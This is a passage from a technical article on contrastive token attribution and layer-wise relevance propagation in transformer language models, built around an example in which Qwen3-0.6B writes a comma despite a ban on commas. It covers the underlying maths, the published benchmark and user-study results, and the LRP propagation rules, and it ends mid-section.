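# Token-level contrastive attribution with layer-wise relevance propagation in language models

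## How a language model scores the next token, and what an attribution method adds

Token-level contrastive attribution is a technique for explaining why a language model wrote one token (a word or a fragment of a word) and not another. It takes the difference between the scores the model gave the two tokens and divides it among the input tokens, giving each a positive or negative share. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the family of rules used to calculate these shares, working backward from the score to the input one layer at a time. Bach and colleagues proposed LRP in 2015 for image classifiers, and later researchers adapted it to the transformer, the kind of neural network used in most current language models.

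Researchers use the technique mainly to diagnose errors. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an example from IFEval, a benchmark of instruction-following. The prompt asks for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, written in a Shakespearean style, and adds, "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma. The paper compares the comma with " and", a continuation that would have followed the rule. The transcript doesn't show why the model broke the rule, because different causes could produce the same text. The instruction may have barely affected the computation, or its effect may have been outweighed by a stronger one, such as the model's tendency to put a comma after this kind of opening phrase.

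### From text to scores

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 151,669 entries, built with byte-level byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so common words become single tokens while rare ones stay in pieces. Punctuation marks are tokens too. A space usually belongs to the same token as the word after it, so the alternative to the comma is " and" with a space in front. The input also contains a few special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends, and everything the model has written so far. When the model chooses what follows "halls", its input therefore includes both the user's request and the words "In the land of thy golden halls".

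The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of learned numbers for every vocabulary entry. A token's row is its embedding, written $x_i$ for the token at position $i$. *Qwen3-0.6B 学习笔记*, a blogger's study notes on the model's configuration file, gives the row length as 1,024. At this stage, a token has the same vector in every sentence.

Context enters over the following layers, of which the model has 28, as Qwen, its developer, states in the model card of the base version. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process in terms of a residual stream: each position has a running vector, which starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds two things to it. With $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $h_i^{(0)} = x_i$,

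$$u_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = u_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(u_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention block is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, 16 per layer in Qwen3-0.6B. At each position a head multiplies the running vector by learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. (To save memory, each pair of heads in this model shares its keys and values.) The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at all positions up to and including $i$ and turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

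$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\big)}.$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query, 128 in this model. Before comparing queries and keys, the model rotates each by an angle that depends on its position, so the weights depend on word order. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and another matrix maps it back to 1,024 numbers for the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the last position, "halls", so the ban on commas can influence the choice only if information about it reaches that position. Some head there must give weight to the position of "commas", or to a later position that already contains that information.

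The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It maps the vector to a longer list of values, 3,072 in this model, applies a non-linear function and maps the result back. These intermediate values are the block's neurons, and each one scales a fixed vector that the block adds to the stream. The Qwen3 models use SwiGLU as the non-linear function. It makes two lists from the same input, passes one through a smooth curve that pushes most negative values towards zero, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

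Before either block reads the stream, the model normalises the vector. Qwen3 uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector $z$ of length $d$ by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor $\gamma_k$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(z)_k = \gamma_k \, \frac{z_k}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_m z_m^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Older models mostly use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries. With either normalization, doubling every entry of the input vector leaves the output practically unchanged. This is harmless in ordinary use but causes problems for some attribution methods.

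After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies the vector at the last position, $h_n$, by the unembedding matrix, which has one column $w_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, its raw score as the next token, and a softmax turns all the logits into probabilities:

$$\ell_t = h_n \cdot w_t, \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{\ell_v}}.$$

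The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. Tan and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so that others could reproduce each run. The model picked the comma because its logit was higher than every other token's. The model then adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the calculation for the next one.

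### What input attribution measures

Anyone who runs an open model can inspect every number in this calculation. But Qwen3-0.6B has 448 attention heads and about 86,000 neurons, and none of their values is the amount by which "commas" raised or lowered the score of the comma. Ferrando and colleagues show that, if the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, a logit is a sum with one term for the last token's own embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP block. This sum shows which components contributed to the score, but not which words did, because a head in the twentieth layer operates on vectors that already mix information from many tokens.

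Input attribution is meant to close this gap. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) defines an attribution method as one that takes input tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an output $y$, and returns the strength $S(x_i)$ of each token's contribution to that output. The score is most useful when it has a sign, positive if the token pushed the output up and negative if it pushed it down. If the model took the ban on commas into account, the words of the ban should get negative scores for the comma. The scores apply only to one output at one position, so a second comma ten words later would need its own set.

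*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to parts of the model, and to training data. Training data attribution traces a model's behavior to the examples it was trained on, for instance to find out whether its use of commas comes from novels or web pages. Some terms are confusing because they are used for more than one kind of attribution. In training data attribution, "leave-one-out" means removing an example from the training set and retraining the model, whereas in input attribution the model stays the same and only the prompt changes.

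Input attribution also differs from asking the model to explain itself. If asked why it used a comma, Qwen3-0.6B would probably give a reason, but it would generate that reason one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reason matches what happened when it scored the comma. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, note that language models generally don't directly reveal which part of the context influenced their output. An attribution method starts from the computation itself. Its scores can still be wrong, but researchers can test them by changing the input and observing the output.

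### Three simple methods

"Contribution" is vague, and attribution methods define it differently. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give three simple definitions for language models. Below, $f(x)$ is the output being explained, for example the logit of the comma.

The gradient method asks how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in a token's embedding. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, and summing their absolute values gives a single score:

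$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad S_{\text{grad}}(x_i) = \lVert g_i \rVert_1.$$

The score has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a word that favoured the comma from one that opposed it. A more serious problem is that a derivative measures only the local slope. Once a token has had its full effect, the output may level off, leaving the slope close to zero however much the token mattered. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found this in an early next-word model. For each of 20 passages, the experiment gradually scaled the input up from nothing to its actual value and recorded the predicted probability of the next word. In all cases but one, the probability started near zero, moved about in the middle and was flat by the end. When the model predicted "than" after "more", the ordinary gradient led to a slightly negative score for "more". Integrated gradients, a method that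 adds up the gradients along the whole path, credited "more" with the prediction. Some of the flattening may come from the softmax, since probabilities cannot go beyond zero or one. Explaining a logit avoids that part of the problem, but not the levelling off inside the network.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the embedding itself:

$$S_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x_i) = g_i \cdot x_i.$$

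Gradient times input gives each token a signed score. For a linear function $f(x) = \sum_i w_i \cdot x_i$, the scores are exact, because each token receives its own term $w_i \cdot x_i$ and the scores add up to the output. Transformers are far from linear, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced the method's failure on them to the attention heads and LayerNorm. Gradient times input measures how the output changes as a vector grows or shrinks along its own direction, and normalisation removes that kind of change. Scores passed back through a normalisation layer therefore add up to almost zero, even when all of the model's later computation depends on the vector. RMSNorm has the same effect. The fix that Ali and colleagues proposed is one of the starting points for LRP in language models.

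Leave-one-out does without derivatives. It removes a token, runs the model again and records the difference:

$$S_{\text{loo}}(x_i) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. Of the three methods this has the plainest meaning, because the score is a change that actually occurs in the model's output. Its best-known drawback is cost. As Liu and colleagues point out, scoring $n$ pieces of text takes $n+1$ forward passes, and reusing stored keys and values saves only about half the work. For the IFEval prompts of Tan and colleagues, 54 tokens long on average, that is no great obstacle. Their prompts from GAIA2, a benchmark in which a model carries out long tasks with simulated apps, average 12,374 tokens, and a full set of scores for a single output token would take more than 12,000 passes. A gradient needs one pass forward and one back, whatever the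 length. Liu and colleagues reached speed-ups of more than 300 times by testing whole paragraphs before single sentences and by letting a smaller model of the same family stand in for the large one, but the result is then an approximation to leave-one-out.

Removal has problems even with unlimited computing power. Zhang and colleagues note that changing one feature at a time misses the joint effects of several. If the user had stated the ban on commas twice, removing either statement might change nothing, so both would score near zero even though together they determined the next token. It is also unclear what counts as removal. Deleting "not" from the user's sentence leaves "You are allowed to use any commas", which reverses the instruction, so the score reflects the new instruction as well as the absence of the old one. Yin and Neubig keep the position and replace the embedding with zeros,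 but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that an ordinary next-token model never learned to treat a zero vector as missing information. The Qwen3 models, which are trained to predict the next token, also lack the special token that represents missing information in models trained to fill in masked words.

### The choices that define a method

Each of these formulas combines two independent choices. The first is whether to explain the logit of the comma, its probability, or, as Tan and colleagues do, the logit difference between the comma and " and". The second is how to trace that number back to the input. Leave-one-out runs the model again, while the gradient methods differentiate the network as it stands. LRP also makes a backward pass, but it uses its own rules for the layers where plain gradients go wrong, and the quality of the scores depends largely on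 those rules.

A backward pass gives a value for each of the 1,024 entries of every embedding, and for the entries of the intermediate vectors. Tan and colleagues add up the values at each position to get one number per token, which they display as a heat map over the prompt. This is easier to read than thousands of separate values, but the sum can hide a token's influence. If one part of a token's vector favours the comma and another part opposes it equally strongly, the values add up to zero and the token appears to have played no role.

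## Explaining a choice between two tokens

In the Japan itinerary, the logits of the comma and " and" come from the same final vector $h_n$, multiplied by two different columns of the unembedding matrix. Call the comma the target token and " and" the contrast token, or foil. The logit difference is then

$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{tgt}} - \ell_{\text{con}} = h_n \cdot w_{\text{tgt}} - h_n \cdot w_{\text{con}} = h_n \cdot (w_{\text{tgt}} - w_{\text{con}}).$$

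The vector in brackets is the same for every prompt, so the context affects $\Delta\ell$ only through $h_n$. We can therefore use an attribution method that starts from $\Delta\ell$ to look for the input tokens that moved $h_n$ towards the column for the comma and away from the column for " and".

The logit difference also has a plain meaning in terms of probabilities. Dividing one softmax probability by the other gives

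$$\frac{p(\text{tgt})}{p(\text{con})} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{tgt}}} / \sum_v e^{\ell_v}}{e^{\ell_{\text{con}}} / \sum_v e^{\ell_v}} = e^{\Delta\ell}, \qquad \Delta\ell = \ln \frac{p(\text{tgt})}{p(\text{con})}.$$

The sum over the vocabulary cancels, so the difference does not depend on the logits of the other 151,667 tokens. If the difference is 0, the two tokens are equally likely. At a difference of 1, the target is about 2.7 times as likely as the other token, and at 5 it is about 148 times as likely. Tan and colleagues analysed only errors with a difference above 1, partly because running a model at a lower numerical precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5.

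The ratio does not show how likely either token was in absolute terms. Probabilities of 54% and 20% have the same ratio as 0.54% and 0.20%.

### Why a single logit is a poor target

It might seem simpler to explain the comma's logit alone. The trouble is that many different sets of logits lead to exactly the same behaviour. Take any vector $c$ and add it to every column of the unembedding matrix, leaving the rest of the model as it is. Each logit becomes

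$$\ell'_t = h_n \cdot (w_t + c) = \ell_t + h_n \cdot c.$$

Every token gains the same amount, so all probabilities stay the same, and so does every text the model could write. The explanation of a single logit nevertheless changes. With gradient times input, for example, the score of input token $i$ becomes

$$S'(x_i) = S(x_i) + \frac{\partial (h_n \cdot c)}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i,$$

where the second term comes entirely from a vector with no influence on the output. In the extreme case, choose $c = -w_{\text{tgt}}$. The comma's column is now zero, its logit is zero for every prompt, and so is every score in its map. The model still writes the comma, yet no word of the prompt appears to have contributed to it. In the logit difference $c$ cancels, because $(w_{\text{tgt}} + c) - (w_{\text{con}} + c) = w_{\text{tgt}} - w_{\text{con}}$.

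A trained model's unembedding matrix is fixed, so its logits have definite values, but next-token training depends only on probabilities and puts little constraint on the part that all logits share. A map of the comma's logit therefore combines whatever favoured the comma with whatever raised or lowered all the logits together.

The logarithm of the comma's probability would also be immune to the added vector. Its gradient is

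$$\nabla \ln p(\text{tgt}) = \sum_v p(v)\, \nabla(\ell_{\text{tgt}} - \ell_v),$$

an average of the contrasts with every token in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. This answers a broader question, why the comma and not something else, and it works badly when the model is confident. At a probability of 99%, the target's own term is zero and the other weights add up to only 0.01, so little remains to distribute.

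### One map minus another

LRP can start from the logit difference without any new rules. The rules vary from layer to layer, but each one calculates the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron from the relevance $R_k$ of the neurons it feeds into:

$$R_j = \sum_k c_{jk} R_k.$$

The coefficient $c_{jk}$ is the fraction of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes back to neuron $j$. It depends on the weights and on the activations from the forward pass, and it is the same whichever output is under explanation. Each layer is thus a fixed matrix acting on the relevance, and so is the whole backward pass. If the pass starts with $\ell_{\text{tgt}}$ at the target token, $-\ell_{\text{con}}$ at the contrast token and zero everywhere else, then for every input token

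$$R_i(\Delta\ell) = R_i(\ell_{\text{tgt}}) - R_i(\ell_{\text{con}}).$$

A contrastive map is the target's map minus the contrast token's map, and a single backward pass produces it directly. The following invented numbers show the effect on the opening "In the land of thy golden halls", assuming that relevance adds up to the logits:

| Input token | Relevance for the comma | Relevance for " and" | Difference |
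|---|---|---|---|
| "halls" | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| "In" | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "commas" | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| All others | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

In the map for the comma alone, "halls" accounts for half the logit. Both a comma and " and" can follow a noun, so "halls" supports the two almost equally. Subtracting the map for " and" reduces its score to 0.2, and the highest score goes to "In", which opens the kind of phrase that a comma often closes. The score for "commas", barely visible in the first map, becomes the largest one against the target.

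Subtracting one map from the other hides how much a token contributed to each candidate. A score of 0.2 could mean that the token contributed almost nothing to either candidate or, as here, a great deal to both, and only the two separate maps show which. Subtraction can also make small errors large relative to the result. If 5.0 and 4.8 are each uncertain by 5%, their difference could lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.7, so even its sign is uncertain. Some of the error may cancel because both maps use the same coefficients, but this is not guaranteed.

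Tan and colleagues divide each heat map by its largest absolute score among the ordinary tokens. This makes the maps easier to read but puts each on its own scale, so subtracting two maps after this step would give a meaningless result.

Contrastive LRP was developed before it was used on language models. According to *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023), Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed a version for image classifiers in 2018 to address a related problem, where the ordinary LRP maps for different classes often highlighted the same features.

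*Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (Chin and Lee, 2025) introduces CT-LRP (Contrastive Token LRP), a newer method with a similar name that works differently. It explains graph neural networks that classify a social media post as a rumour or not from the post and its replies. CT-LRP scores the tokens separately for each class. If a token has a positive score for both the predicted class and another class, the method removes the token, runs the classifier again, and keeps the token only if removing it lowers the predicted class's output more than the other's. It also discards tokens with negative scores. Applied to the table above, CT-LRP would either keep "halls" at its full 5.0 or drop it, depending on the removal test, and it would always drop "commas", the only word that shows the effect of the ban.

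Chin and Lee compared CT-LRP with ordinary token-level LRP on nine combinations of model and dataset, measuring how often the prediction changed after they deleted the highlighted tokens. CT-LRP did better on seven, equally well on one and worse on one. CT-LRP uses deletion to select its tokens, so we would expect it to have some advantage on a deletion test, and the result is not evidence for or against explaining a logit difference.

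### Choosing the contrast token

The contrast token determines which influences cancel. Yin and Neubig illustrate this with GPT-2, an early open language model, which continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Without a contrast token, gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". That word helps explain why an "-ing" form follows, but not why the model prefers "barking" to "crying" or "walking". With "crying" as the contrast token, "dog" stands out, since dogs bark more often than they cry. With "walking", the important word is "stop", which suggests something unwelcome. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues make the same point about text classifiers in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021). The reasons for labelling someone a dentist rather than an accountant can differ from the reasons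 for choosing dentist over surgeon.

For the Japan itinerary, " and" is a useful contrast to the comma because it obeys the ban on commas. A token that joins a comma to a quotation mark would be a poor contrast because the ban counts against both candidates, so the ban's effect would largely cancel even if the model had fully accounted for it. A completely unsuitable word would also be a poor contrast, because most of the map would show why the sentence needs a comma or a conjunction at all.

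Yin and Neubig also examined which contrast tokens the model rules out using similar evidence. They took ten frequent words from each of eight parts of speech as targets, paired each with 10,000 alternatives in 500 sentences, and grouped alternatives with similar attribution maps. With two attribution methods, this produced 800 million explanations and took about 48 hours on eight graphics processors. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other feminine pronouns. For "black", colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "English" another. These groups made finer distinctions than embedding similarity, which places "he" and "they" among the nearest neighbours of "she". Other groups look less meaningful. Both "back" and "five" have a group made up largely of very common words such as "the", "to" and "a", which may reflect word frequency more than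 any linguistic distinction.

Often several alternatives would have been acceptable. Linearity makes their relationship simple: two maps for the same target differ by exactly the map of one contrast token against the other, because

$$(\ell_{\text{tgt}} - \ell_b) - (\ell_{\text{tgt}} - \ell_c) = \ell_c - \ell_b.$$

The choice of contrast token matters little if each input token contributes similarly to the logits of $b$ and $c$. A single backward pass can also explain the target's logit minus the average logit of several contrast tokens, although averaging may hide differences between their attributions.

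Tan and colleagues checked how much the choice of contrast mattered in 12 of their error cases. Their standard contrast was a highly ranked alternative that led the model back to a correct answer, and they added three other pairs per case. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores were the same as with the standard contrast, whereas two random sets of ten from a 54-token prompt would share about two. The comparison covers only tokens that supported the error, so it does not show whether the negative scores, where an ignored instruction ought to appear, are equally stable.

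### Grammatical tests and a user study

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive maps are better than ordinary ones, though not with LRP. They used the gradient norm (an unsigned score), gradient times input, and erasure (their version of leave-one-out), and replaced the target token's output with the difference between its output and the contrast token's. For gradient times input and erasure, the new map is the difference between two ordinary maps, as in LRP. This doesn't hold for the gradient norm, because the norm of a difference is generally not the difference between the norms. If two gradients have equal length but point in opposite directions, subtracting their norms gives zero, even though the input token strongly affects the choice.

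The first test used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The word that decides between the two pronouns is "teenagers", so a good explanation should rank it highly. Yin and Neubig wrote rules to find the deciding word in 12 kinds of sentence pair, covering for instance agreement between subject and verb. They then measured its mean reciprocal rank in the explanations for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which have 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters. A deciding word in first place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2, in third as 1/3, and so on:

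| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.58 | – | 0.59 | – |

The contrastive version did better in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.07. Random scores did almost as well as several of the methods, because the sentences are short and contain few words besides the deciding one. The results were less uniform on another measure, the sum of the scores on the deciding words. For gradient times input on GPT-2, this sum fell from 0.25 to 0.15 with the contrastive version.

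The averages also hide large differences between kinds of sentence. For GPT-2 with gradient times input, the contrastive method raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.47 to 0.79 on pronoun gender, where the deciding word is typically about three tokens back. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.51 on pairs like "this mouse" and "this mice", where "this" comes immediately before the noun. The ordinary method does well on these pairs because it tends to mark the preceding token regardless of which word decides the choice. But a contrastive method should also find "this", since that word determines whether "mouse" or "mice" is correct, so the drop is a real failure. It suggests that part of the average gain comes from no longer favouring the preceding token, which helps in some sentences and hurts in others.

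Yin and Neubig split the GPT-2 results by whether the model gave the grammatical word a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The contrastive versions were better on every measure when it did, but the results were mixed when it didn't. The mixed results matter for diagnosing errors, but they are hard to interpret because a model that writes "herself" after "teenagers" may have made little use of "teenagers", in which case a faithful explanation should rank that word low.

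In the user study, ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. The 20 word pairs included "actor" and "actress", "snow" and "winter", and "son" and "brother". For each pair, a participant saw 40 sentences, either without an explanation or with one of four kinds. The model was right in half the sentences, so knowing the correct word gave no advantage. The study collected 4,000 answers:

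| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.00% | 62.12% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.62% | 63.88% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62% | 64.88% |

The contrastive versions improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over the ordinary ones, or 12 or 13 more correct guesses per 800 answers in each comparison. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and word pairs also estimated the effect at 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the conventional limit of significance. The effect on perceived usefulness was clearer, mainly because of erasure. In the half of the sentences where GPT-2 was wrong, participants guessed correctly 52.25% of the time with either contrastive method, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

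### Comparison with human explanations

People are often said to explain things contrastively, which would make contrastive maps closer to human reasoning. Eberle and colleagues tested this by applying LRP to the logit difference. They trained RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 models, each in three sizes, on four text classification tasks.

On the two tasks with only positive and negative labels, contrast made practically no difference. For RoBERTa, the correlation between ordinary and contrastive scores was above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two classes the ordinary explanation already takes the only alternative into account, and the algebra of the softmax supports this. Training changes the two classes' weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts. If both vectors start near zero, they remain nearly opposite, so $\ell_1 \approx -\ell_2$ and $\Delta\ell \approx 2\ell_1$, which makes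 the contrastive map about twice the ordinary one.

The main experiment had five classes: psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist and physician. Three annotators marked words in each of 100 short biographies to show why the person was, say, a nurse. In a second version of the task, the question was why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. People marked four words on average for this contrastive question, instead of eight, but their explanations matched the models' about as well as before. Over all five professions, agreement between human and LRP explanations mostly varied by no more than 0.06, whether or not either explanation was contrastive.

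This is evidence against the claim that contrast brings explanations closer to human ones, at least for choices among a few classes, but it is weaker evidence about next-token prediction. On the biographies, the rank correlation between ordinary and contrastive scores was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa and 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2, which both had a small output layer for the five professions. It was only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which generates the profession as text and so selects from a whole vocabulary. Eberle and colleagues conclude that contrast is probably most useful for models that generate text.

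Agreement with people is also a doubtful standard for a method meant to find errors. The annotators never marked gendered words as a reason for someone's profession, but the models' five highest-scoring words included them, especially for nurses and surgeons, the two professions with the most uneven gender balance in the data. If those scores are correct, the models relied on gender, and an explanation that agreed better with the annotators would have hidden this.

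## Passing relevance through linear layers, activations and normalisation

LRP sets the coefficients $c_{jk}$ using a rule for each kind of operation in a transformer. The operations outside attention are linear layers, additions, activation functions, products and normalisation.

### Conservation and the origin of LRP

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to divide an image classifier's output among the pixels. They defined LRP by a set of constraints, which many different coefficients can satisfy. The main constraint is conservation: relevance must add up to the same total in every layer. If $R_{i,k}^{(l)}$ is the relevance of entry $k$ in the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and the model has $L$ layers, then

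$$\Delta\ell = \sum_{i,k} R_{i,k}^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_{i,k} R_{i,k}^{(1)} = \sum_{i,k} R_{i,k}^{(0)}.$$

The last sum runs over the token embeddings. The equation holds if every neuron passes back exactly the relevance it received, so that $\sum_j c_{jk} = 1$ for each $k$.

Bach and colleagues showed with a counterexample that conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. Suppose one input contributes 6 to an output and another contributes −2, for a total of 4. Dividing the 4 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives the inputs 3 and 1. The total is right, but the second input now appears to support a decision it opposed.

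LRP moved from images to text before transformers became common. *What is relevant in a text document?* used it to score words for or against each class in a text classifier, and other work extended it to recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied LRP to a translation transformer, but only to score attention heads. It stopped the backward pass before the input words and ignored the activation functions. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), early versions of LRP for transformers also skipped the MLP blocks, and the 2023 study of professions by Eberle and colleagues was the first to cover a complete transformer.

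### Linear layers

A linear layer computes $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, where $a_j$ is the value of input neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ a weight and $b_k$ a constant called the bias. Neuron $j$ contributes $a_j w_{jk}$ to the result. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of $z_k$ in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k.$$

The stabiliser $\epsilon$ is a positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. (It is unrelated to the constant in RMSNorm, which has the same symbol.)

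For example, two inputs with values 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias contribute 6 and −2, giving an output of 4. If the output neuron has a relevance of 1 and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the inputs receive 6/4 = 1.5 and −2/4 = −0.5. The first input receives more than the neuron's relevance because the second cancels part of its contribution. If the neuron counted against the comma, with a relevance of −1, the shares would be −1.5 and 0.5. The second input would then count in favour of the comma, since it reduced the output of a neuron that counted against it.

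Now change the second weight to −5.9. The contributions nearly cancel and the output falls to 0.1. With the same relevance of 1, the shares depend heavily on the stabiliser:

| $\epsilon$ | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | −59.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 54.5 | −53.6 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | −29.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5.5 | −5.4 | 0.09 |

A larger stabiliser limits the size of the shares by absorbing relevance, and at $\epsilon = 1$ about 91% of it disappears. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used that value for the final layer of a tissue-image classifier. Whether 1 is large depends on the typical size of the layer's outputs. Arras and colleagues call the choice "kind of arbitrary" and prefer a gradient-based implementation, which needs no division.

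The table shows an extreme case, because a neuron with a small output usually has little relevance. If this neuron fed the logit difference directly with a weight of 0.25, its relevance would be 1 at an output of 4 but only 0.025 at an output of 0.1. At the smaller output, the inputs' shares would be about 1.5 and −1.475, which are large relative to the neuron's relevance but no larger than the inputs' effects on the logit difference. Shares become extremely large when a rule gives a neuron relevance regardless of its output.

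Image models often need a different rule for linear layers. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found that the epsilon rule produced noisy maps in vision transformers, so they switched to a rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. They saw no such noise in language models and kept the epsilon rule there. Tan and colleagues apply AttnLRP, the resulting variant of LRP, to their benchmark errors.

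### Additions and activation functions

When an attention or MLP block adds a value $m$ to an entry $h$ of the residual stream, the sum's relevance $R$ splits in proportion to the two summands:

$$R_h = \frac{h}{h+m}\,R, \qquad R_m = \frac{m}{h+m}\,R.$$

Splitting relevance at a residual addition in proportion to the two terms is the epsilon rule with both weights equal to 1 and no stabiliser. If the residual stream holds 3 and the block adds 1, three quarters of the relevance stays in the stream and one quarter goes into the block. The rule is easy to justify because addition is linear, but it produces large opposing shares when a block cancels something an earlier layer added. If the block adds −2.9 to the 3, the stream gets 30 times the relevance of the sum and the block gets −29 times. These shares may largely cancel in earlier layers if both lead back to the same token, but if they lead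 to different tokens, both tokens get large scores for information that hardly reached the output.

An activation function has one input and one output, so its rule is simply

$$R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}}.$$

Achtibat and colleagues justify this rule by noting that no other input could receive the relevance. The rule also avoids a problem with ordinary gradients. SwiGLU uses the activation $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = -3$, its value is about −0.14 and its slope is about −0.09. Gradient times input would therefore give the input a score of about +0.26, which has the wrong sign and is almost twice the size of the output.

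The rule does not account for thresholds. Suppose a neuron makes commas more likely, and the words of an instruction banning commas push its input far below zero. Its output drops to almost nothing, so it receives almost no relevance and passes almost none back to the words that suppressed it. Leave-one-out could detect their effect, since removing the instruction might reactivate the neuron. A low LRP score for an instruction therefore does not prove that the instruction had no effect.

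### Gated MLPs

The two factors that SwiGLU multiplies are $s = \text{SiLU}(g)$ and $v$, where $g$ and $v$ are outputs of separate linear layers. Gradient times input credits each factor with the whole product, so the total doubles. AttnLRP gives half to each:

$$R_s = R_v = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{sv}.$$

One argument for giving each factor half the relevance uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could enter. If both factors start at zero, the first to enter leaves the product at zero, and the second raises it to its full value. Each factor comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half.

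*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* used a different rule, which divides a product's relevance between its factors in proportion to their values. For $3 \times 1$ the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, but for $3 \times (-3)$ the denominator is zero and the shares are undefined. The rule also depends on scale, because doubling one factor and halving the other changes the shares but not the product. Another rule, which Arras and colleagues trace back to recurrent networks, treats one factor as a fixed gate and gives all the relevance to the other.

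An equal split doesn't reflect which factor made the difference in a given sentence. If $v$ is much the same in every context and $s$ is large only after an opening phrase, $s$ explains the unusual output but still gets only half the relevance. The split affects token scores indirectly, by changing which entries of the vector receive relevance and therefore how it divides among tokens in earlier layers. The position's total relevance is the same under any split that adds up to one, because both factors come from the vector at that position, as long as the linear layers have no biases and the stabiliser is negligible.

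### Normalisation

Ali and colleagues calculated how much relevance gradient times input loses at a normalisation layer. For LayerNorm, the share that fails to reach the input is

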